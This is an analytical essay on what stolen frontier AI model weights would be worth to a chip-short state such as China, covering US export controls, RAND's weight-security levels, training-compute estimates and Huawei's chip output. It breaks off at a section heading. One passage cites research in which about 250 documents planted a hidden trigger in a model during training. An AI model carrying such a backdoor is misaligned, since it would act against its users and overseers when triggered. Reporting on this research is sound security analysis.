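# What Stolen AI Model Weights Are Worth to a State Short of Chips

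## The argument and the chip rules it rests on

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have built most of the strongest AI models, and each finished model exists as a file that an intruder could copy. Some security researchers, AI developers and US officials argue that a state without enough chips to train a leading model has more to gain from stealing one than a state with chips to spare, because the thief skips the computing that training requires.

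### Weights, training and running

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with a very large set of stored numbers, called the model weights, in a fixed series of multiplications and additions. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given date, take up terabytes. The architecture, which is much smaller, specifies where each weight enters the calculation. Someone who has both can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's involvement or restrictions.

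The weights begin as random numbers. In training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text, checks each prediction against the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, reuses the weights without changing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and less than half a cent per thousand tokens for inference. At those prices, the training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of inference.

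Researchers count this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP, and a chip's speed is the number it does per second. Nvidia's H100, which became the standard AI chip in 2023, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Large clusters run well below that peak. At 40% of peak, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a legal threshold discussed below, would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

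Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, does about 15% as many operations per second as an H100, so 100,000 H20s count as about 15,000 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, which is a weakness when estimating whether someone can run a model. Inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch weights from its memory, and the H20 does that somewhat faster than the H100.

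### Five premises

The argument sounds like a single claim but contains five, and any of them could fail.

1. Export controls limit the chips a rival state can get. The test is a count, first of the chips China makes and buys openly, then of those that smugglers bring in and that Chinese firms rent abroad.
2. Too few chips limit the models the rival can train. If so, the shortage should show up in how far Chinese models trail American ones, and in what Chinese developers say holds them back.
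3. Stolen weights need no training. The test is to measure the compute that a thief would avoid spending. This comes first, since the other premises hardly matter if the saving is small.
4. The thief can run the model. The test sets the chips a short-handed state could spare against what a frontier model demands.
5. The advantage lasts long enough to matter. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given level of ability requires, so the test is to adjust the saving for them.

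Two of these are in tension. A chip shortage severe enough to keep a state from training a frontier model may also keep it from running one for many users, and a state with enough chips to run a stolen model at scale may have enough to train something close to it. The argument is strongest for a state between these extremes, and whether China is one is a quantitative question.

### Who made the argument, and who doubts it

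RAND's advice to AI companies on protecting weights first explained why weights deserve more protection than, for instance, training data. It argued that weights bring together all the expensive ingredients of a model, so anyone who wants to reproduce them needs the compute, the data and the algorithmic improvements. A thief needs only compute for inference and the architecture, which RAND thought was harder to keep secret than the weights and could perhaps be inferred from them. The premises about training and running models come from this argument, which RAND made about any attacker, however many chips it has.

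In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, China holds only about 12% of the world's AI compute, partly because of export controls, and is falling behind. Its leaders plan to steal the leading American company's model weights. They expect only one chance, because the company will notice and tighten its security, so they debate whether to take the current model or wait for a better one. They wait, and steal the next model in February 2027. The scenario isn't evidence that any government reasons this way, but the hesitation is realistic. If a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear, its worth depends partly on when it is stolen.

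At about the same time, The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argued that Chinese developers with access to unreleased American models could "bypass U.S. semiconductor export controls". It described a different route from RAND's, in which the thief would use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of the stolen one. The thief would have to do some training, but could then serve users with fewer chips. The piece also argued that the models companies keep for internal use are better targets than the ones they sell, because they are more advanced.

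Developers have mostly argued for the premises about chips. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy essay from May 2026, described compute as the constraint that keeps Chinese companies from catching up, and attributed how close they are to talent, smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. Anthropic competes with those companies and would gain from tighter controls, so its view of how well the controls work needs checking against independent counts. The essay also said that companies need a minimum of compute even to distil, which bears on theft as well.

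US officials have publicly complained more about distillation than about stolen weights. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that China-based companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation requires only the model's answers, which anyone with an account can collect. The copier must then train a model on those answers and gets only an approximation, whereas a thief with the weights has the original model.

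The cheaper route is one reason to doubt that a state would bother with the harder one. Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave a congressional commission other reasons on 30 April 2026. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) testified that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently because the two countries have different goals. American companies want the most capable system at any cost, while Chinese companies want wide use and offer free models that are good enough for many purposes and cheap to make. A state in that position has less use for the best model.

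Beijing also distrusts foreign AI and blocks American services. Lohn pointed to research in which as few as 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model during training, and a thief would have trouble ruling out such a trigger in stolen weights. Having the weights also does not give a thief the knowledge to make the next model. Lohn made a similar point about chipmaking machines, whose stolen designs are of limited use without the engineers' decades of experience in keeping the machines running. Stolen weights are more useful than stolen designs because they work as they are, but they become outdated.

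Lohn found the incentives for theft mixed and did not conclude that theft is unlikely. In Lohn's account, the incentives are shifting because leading models now give an advantage in hacking. Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, was not on open sale, so China could learn its capabilities only by stealing it. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen presented the models as a danger to China, which gives China at least as much reason to defend itself as to steal them.

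### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The first premise depends on what the controls have forbidden, which has changed almost every year. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. Companies now needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, to sell China any chip that crossed two thresholds at once. The first was a score of 4,800 for arithmetic speed, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16). The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The rule also restricted chipmaking tools, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan, where several of the most important toolmakers are based, added their own limits.

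Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed but slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second. For about a year, Chinese firms could lawfully buy chips nearly as good for training as the ones they could no longer get. The bureau ended this on 17 October 2023 by dropping the condition about links and adding a test of speed relative to the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just under a lower threshold of 2,400 in the new rule. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip and that Chinese chipmakers mostly had to import.

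In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, and for any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. Nvidia expected the change to cost it up to $5.5 billion. The earlier limits were based on arithmetic performance, which matters most for training, but the new rule covered a chip whose strength was running models. A thief would want that kind of chip to run stolen weights.

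The administration began to loosen the rules in July 2025, when it said it would license the H20 again. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic, has more and faster memory, and scores more than six times as high as the H20. The government would take 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 a new rule replaced near-automatic refusal for such chips with case-by-case review. China had bought none by late April, according to testimony from the commerce secretary that Lohn cited.

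All of these rules governed sales. Anthropic noted in May 2026 that Chinese firms could still use controlled chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, because the law did not cover remote access. A November 2026 rule on rented chips addresses this gap. "The controls" have therefore meant different things in different years, so a chip count has to be given with its year.

### The 2025 rule on weights

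For four months the United States also had a rule on the weights themselves. The bureau published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The framework sorted countries by how freely they could buy American AI chips. It also placed export controls on closed weights, the ones a developer keeps private, for the first time. The controls covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An exporter would have needed a licence to send these models' weights to most countries, and could have expected a refusal for China.

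The bureau reasoned that the most capable models could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction or mount cyber attacks, and that anyone who obtained a copy could duplicate it and pass it on at almost no cost. Chip controls don't stop a finished model from being copied, so the rule controlled weights as well as chips. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted closed models weaker than the strongest open one, since restricting them would be pointless when anyone could download a better model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so any such rule faces the same difficulty.

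Export rules apply to sellers and don't bind thieves, so the framework would have affected theft mainly through its requirement that companies protect models they stored or trained overseas. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, including its control on model weights. It said the framework would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier.

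### How well the companies guard their weights

The value of stolen weights matters only if someone might be able to steal them. RAND's report supplied the security scale that most people in the field now use. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, it sorted attackers by their resources and defined five security levels by the strongest group that a system could probably stop.

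| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking services, of the sort they can run more than 100 times a year |
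| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

To reach level 3, a company must keep the weights in a few central places, reduce the number of people with access, and let those people work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard. It must also run a programme against insider threats, hire outside teams to attack it continually, and maintain two independent layers of defence. Level 4 adds measures such as isolated storage and hardware that caps how fast data can leave, which would slow the theft of a file of several terabytes. RAND offered these lists as guidance and warned against reading them as a complete standard, so a rating is an inexact expert judgement.

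On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), a summary of the story in India's Free Press Journal, quotes Brianna Rosen, who has studied the practices of both firms and used to work for the National Security Council, as saying they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". By RAND's definitions, that means they have a fair chance of stopping criminals but no good assurance against a state.

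*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the story relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not confirm it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, since an outside reviewer can miss defences. But Anthropic had conceded most of the substance in its own risk report in August, which described sophisticated insiders, and states that use previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The report added that no frontier developer meets the standard its models call for. A company has little reason to exaggerate such weaknesses, so the admission is better evidence than the anonymous ratings.

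Real incidents offer limited support for this. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day permanently leaked. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI, though breaking into a company falls some way short of stealing its weights. Companies are responding, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. But stopping a determined state would take more than hiring. Rosen's list of defences includes cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access, all of which could slow the development of new models.

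## Measuring the training compute that a theft would save

A theft saves the compute that the thief would otherwise have used to build an equivalent model. That is usually less than the developer used, because a company at the frontier tries failed approaches that a follower can avoid. But outsiders can estimate the developer's compute more easily, so it makes sense to start with that figure and subtract what a follower would not have needed.

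### What goes into a model

Developers now train leading models in two main stages. The first, pretraining, is a long period of learning to predict the next token. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems and programming, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Much of this second stage is inference, because the model has to generate every attempt. Both stages are part of the final training run, which produces the model people use.

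Developers use a great deal of compute outside the final training run. Researchers test ideas at small scale, then at larger scales to see whether they still work. Some big runs fail, and others produce models that the company never releases. Developers also run existing models to generate training material, known as synthetic data. All of this is research compute, and a thief gets the benefit of it only for the stolen model.

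Reinforcement learning adds more ability than its share of the compute would suggest. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, collects figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. On a scale that combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1, which had far more reinforcement learning, scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining run and a lower loss of 0.876, but it scores only 137. The research group Epoch AI guessed that the extra training for OpenAI's early reasoning models used 1% to 30% as much compute as training the models they started from. Stealing weights after pretraining but before reinforcement learning would therefore save most of the compute, but the stolen model would lack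 much of the ability.

### Estimating a run from outside

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and outsiders have to reconstruct it. If they know roughly which chips a company used and for how long, they can multiply:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI had satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and a third-party estimate. These suggested that training used a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, meaning the chips achieved 35% of their peak speed, the run would have taken between 1.1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations. The high figure is nearly five times the low one, even with utilisation fixed at 35%.

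The evidence is thinner for most models. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. Its estimate for Sora Turbo, a video model, was between 10^24 and 10^26, a hundredfold range.

Other estimates begin with money, or end with it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, converted one into the other like this:

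cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

One analysis assumes that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of peak speed and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then costs about $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate, because generating text uses the chips less efficiently. The main text assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for this stage, while the appendix assumes 1% to 10%. A researcher who chose the wrong end of those ranges could misjudge the chip time by a factor of ten or more.

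Outsiders can't observe failed runs, experiments and synthetic data separately, so they estimate research compute as a whole. They take a company's total spending on research and development, from leaked accounts or a stock-market filing, and subtract the estimated cost of the final runs. Errors in either number carry into the result. For 2024, for example, Epoch AI had to interpret a report that OpenAI was spreading the cost of its research compute over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implied $2 billion of research compute that year, whereas three years would have implied $3 billion.

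### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. A LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quoted the further remark that many of the models "used considerably less" and noted Anthropic's clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning.

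One of the replies shows that a careful outsider's estimate can be off by about a factor of two. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed guesses about model sizes, had estimated that Anthropic used about 50,000 H100s to pretrain its Opus 4 models. After the disclosure, he cut that to about 25,000. Anthropic had corrected outsiders before. In March 2025, Willison (2025), a software blogger, posted a note in which a writer reported hearing from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Those two claims are consistent, since $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 operations at $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation.

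The statement covers only "most" of the models Anthropic has released. Nesov pointed out that it would still be true if Anthropic had used more than 10^26 operations for the largest ones, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic's charts also include three internal models from August to November 2026, and the latest scores 186.3 on the company's version of the combined benchmark scale, against 179.4 for the best model on sale. If unreleased models are the better target, as The Cipher Brief's piece argued, the statement leaves out the most valuable one.

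The figure may not apply to other companies either. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who made the same disclosure that day, said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports this and says Anthropic made the disclosure because it wants lawmakers to lower the threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10^26 operations to 10^25. The disclosure supports that change, but McCandlish conceded that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. The disclosure could also weaken Anthropic's case for tight chip controls by making frontier training appear to need less compute, so the company had little to gain from understating the number.

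Most available comparisons are older. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Epoch AI still concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, and forecast that GPT-5's successor would probably use more.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. Stock-market filings allow rough totals for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that each spent around $30 million in a year on the final training runs of all its released models. In the middle of their ranges for price and utilisation, $30 million buys about 10^25 operations, so no single model's final run can have used more than that.

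| Model or developer | Final training compute, in FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 1.1 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 | Cluster size and duration, at 35% utilisation |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 | Outside estimate |
| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | About 4 × 10^25 | Outside guess |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10^26 | Anthropic's statement |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10^24 | Outside estimate |
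| MiniMax, one year's models combined | About 10^25 | Spending |
| Z.ai, one year's models combined | About 10^25 | Spending |

The largest Chinese training runs may well be bigger than these, but a run's size is a poor guide to the model's quality. Epoch AI guessed that ByteDance's Doubao Pro was inefficient for its training compute, and thought the same of xAI's Grok 3 and 4. Epoch estimates that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically.

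### From operations to chips

Whether a rival could carry out such a run depends on how many chips it would occupy. In 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), an H100 with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, working at 35% utilisation, completes about 2.7 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 37,000 H100s. China's stock is an estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so the run would take up 1.3% of it for three months.

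The next table varies the size of the run and the utilisation. The 5 × 10^26 row uses the top of the range for GPT-4.5. The last row uses Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model. Anthropic has postponed that model's pretraining by at least six weeks.

| Run size, in FLOP | H100s for 90 days at 35% utilisation | Share of China's stock | H100s for 90 days at 15% utilisation | Share of China's stock |
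|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,700 | 0.1% | 8,600 | 0.3% |
| 10^26 | 37,000 | 1.3% | 86,000 | 3.1% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 184,000 | 6.6% | 429,000 | 15% |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 551,000 | 20% | 1,286,000 | 46% |

Reinforcement learning raises the number of chips needed. If a developer spends half of the same 10^26 operations on pretraining at 35% utilisation and half on reinforcement learning at 10%, the run needs about 83,000 H100s for 90 days instead of 37,000. A developer willing to wait 180 days needs half as many chips. Matching the arithmetic of 37,000 H100s would take nearly 250,000 H20s, and the developer would have to connect them well enough to train a single model.

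Even so, the 2026 Claude figure implies that a final run would use a low share of China's chips on any reasonable assumption. China has enough chips for several final runs of 10^26 operations at once. Only the next generation of runs, if Nesov is about right, would use a large share of the national stock. If a chip shortage is what keeps Chinese developers from matching today's frontier models, the reason must be something other than the size of one run. It could be the chips needed for research before the run, the chips kept busy serving customers, or the limited number that any one developer can get.

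### Research compute

The best-known estimate of the split between final runs and research comes from Epoch AI, which calculated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of the models it released. Denain and Wu later compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, using the filings those two companies made before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

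The final training run's share of research and development compute at the frontier may have shrunk since then. OpenAI's projected spending on this compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5 used a smaller final run than GPT-4.5. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, a single run of 10^26 operations would cost between 1% and 6% of that quarter's bill. This comparison is rough because the bill also covers serving customers and Anthropic trains several models a year.

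A follower would not have to repeat all of a leader's research, because some of it leaks without any theft. Ideas spread through publications, rumours and researchers who change jobs, and a follower can study how a leading model behaves. A follower should therefore put a larger share of its compute into final runs than a leader does. MiniMax's figure fits that prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu declined to draw a firm conclusion from three companies. Both Chinese developers spent most of their research and development compute on something other than final runs, so they still had to experiment, whatever they learned from leading developers.

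These shares give a rough range for the compute a theft would save. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations takes 79 million H100-hours, or about 9,000 H100s for a year. If final runs are between 10% and 23% of a developer's research and development spending, the full effort behind that run would take about 40,000 to 94,000 H100s for a year. These larger figures overstate what a thief saves, since the same research also feeds other models and a follower would have learned part of it without doing the research itself. But 9,000 is too low for most rivals, because it assumes that they could train as efficiently as Anthropic and get everything right the first time.

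These percentages are shares of spending, though people often misread them as shares of FLOP. Spending buys chip time, and chips do less work per hour in experiments because of waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If final runs take 10% of spending at 35% utilisation and research takes the other 90% at 15%, the final runs perform about 21% of the FLOP. Research then takes nine times as much money and chip time as the final runs but performs less than four times as many FLOP.

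Comparing one company's final training run with another's whole budget is just as misleading. Epoch AI thinks many claims about how cheaply DeepSeek trained R1 are overstated. A fair comparison is between R1's 4 × 10^24 operations and the guess for o1's final run, which differ tenfold. Comparing R1's final run with OpenAI's $5 billion would leave out the cost of DeepSeek's experiments.

The categories of compute use are themselves blurry. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips. It would count the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning as "internal inference", together with the company's own coding agents. An outsider who took "inference" to mean serving customers would badly misjudge how such a company uses its compute. In the paper's hypothetical example, a developer puts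 64% of its compute into making models more capable and 19% into serving customers.

### The chips one developer can assemble

Comparing one training run with a national total, as the 1.3% figure does, is a common mistake, because no developer can use all of its country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, image generators and smaller companies' models.

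Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents available, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. The estimate for Anthropic could be off by 30% to 45% either way. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 3% of Anthropic's chips for 90 days, leaving plenty for experiments.

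The number of chips a company owns can differ from the number it uses. Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents, but it rents many of them out and uses others for its own products, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the chips they ran. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but new chips take months to install, and perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

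Estimates of how many chips a developer uses rest on indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) arrives at 1.74 million for OpenAI by converting the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity that the company disclosed into chips, based on what Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million, but the two methods differ by about 30% for the end of 2024. For Anthropic, the main source is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which deserves less trust than a company's own disclosure because OpenAI is a rival.

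H100-equivalents can also mislead because the unit has more than one definition. Epoch AI defines it by speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while the conversion above uses 16-bit arithmetic, in which the H100 is half as fast. The two definitions agree only for chips that are also twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Nesov notes that Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so a Rubin counts as more than twice as many H100s on the 8-bit scale as on the 16-bit scale.

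The two Chinese developers with public accounts could not have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4.5 and also paid for their research. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in the year to September 2025. At $2 an hour, that bought about 70 million H100-hours, less than the 79 million that one run of 10^26 operations requires. Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, and the same run would have used nearly three quarters of it. It is unclear from their accounts whether a lack of chips or of money limited them, and a government that wanted such a model could supply the money.

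MiniMax and Z.ai both spent far more on research and development compute than on inference. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025 and $142 million on research and development compute. Z.ai spent $9 million and $183 million, respectively, in the first half of the year. American developers used a much larger share of their compute for inference. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025 and $4.1 billion on research and development, and OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two. Competing demand for inference is a more plausible constraint on a large Chinese company with a mass audience than on MiniMax or Z.ai.

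A larger Chinese developer, with the same share of China's chips as OpenAI had of the world's (10% to 15%), would have 280,000 to 420,000 H100-equivalents. If it used half of them for research and development, as OpenAI did, and gave 10% to 23% of that half to final runs, it could complete between one and five runs of 10^26 operations a year at 35% utilisation, or two at most at 15%. It could therefore train a model the size of most 2026 Claudes. It would have about a quarter to a third of the chips that Anthropic had at the end of 2025, which would mainly leave it with less compute for experiments.

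## Counting the chips China makes and buys openly

The figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China's chips comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article by Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. It includes the chips that Chinese companies make, the foreign chips they buy lawfully, smuggled chips, and the chips Chinese firms rent abroad. The chips China makes and buys openly are just under half of the total, and they are the easiest to count because they appear in company accounts and production data.

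### How analysts count production

An AI chip is an assembly of parts. One or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. A factory prints many dies on a silicon wafer and discards the faulty ones. Another plant then joins the good dies and the memory in one package. A shortage of either part caps output, so analysts work out how many chips each would allow and take the lower number:

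chips = the lower of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (usable memory ÷ memory per chip)

Making dies was an early obstacle. Export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as Taiwan's TSMC. Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect. In an illustration, Epoch AI assumed that 70% of the 137-square-millimetre dies for a Huawei phone chip work. At the same defect rate, about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 35% of 400-square-millimetre ones. Huawei reduced its die size by roughly that much between the Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, and the Ascend 950 of 2026. For the 910C, it also bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company in 2024.

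SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an earlier forecast by a chip research firm, predicted that Huawei would become able to make millions of chips, then run short of HBM a year later. The memory shortage has arrived, and Epoch AI estimated its size from the stockpile. Chinese firms amassed about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of foreign HBM before the American ban of December 2024 took effect. If Huawei received 80% of them, it had about 166 million gigabytes. Its chips of late 2024 and 2025 contained about 97 million gigabytes, but making them used about 122 million because only about 80% of packages work. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough to finish another 280,000 Ascend 910Cs. Memory smuggled in during 2025 raises that to 430,000, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to exhaust the stockpile in 2026.

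For the rest of its 2026 production, Huawei has split the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR uses slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity, and the 950DT uses scarce HBM. The unit counts below are Epoch AI's median estimates. The last column multiplies them by each chip's speed relative to an H100, about 0.5 for the 950 and 0.77 for the 910C.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
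|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The column adds up to 870,000 H100-equivalents, which matches Epoch AI's total of 880,000 within rounding. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, nearly four times as many as Huawei, and they are on average more than six times as fast as Huawei's. That gives Nvidia 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's total is less than 4% of that, or 6% at the edge of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

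The 4% compares two companies' output in a single year and doesn't measure what China can do. Even so, 880,000 H100-equivalents would increase the 1.8 million that Zakaria counted inside China by nearly half, and on paper they could carry out more than 20 training runs of 10^26 operations at the same time.

### How far to trust the production estimate

The supply of Chinese HBM is the least certain input. Epoch AI expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC to supply enough HBM for 240,000 chips in 2026. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming a source. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cited a Reuters report from October that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory,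 was usable, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix of South Korea. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3. *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that limited production has since begun.

Even if Huawei received no Chinese HBM in 2026, its output would fall by only about 120,000 H100-equivalents, to 3.3% of Nvidia's, because the company depends so little on Chinese HBM so far. An error in the estimate of Chinese HBM supply will matter far more in 2027, when the foreign stockpile has gone.

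Rising prices confirm the shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, which would give the chip about 30% as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the new price, it offers about a sixth as much per dollar as the B300.

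The conversion to H100-equivalents uses theoretical speed, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than their H100-equivalents suggest. It reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan, however, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible.

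### What China already had at the end of 2025

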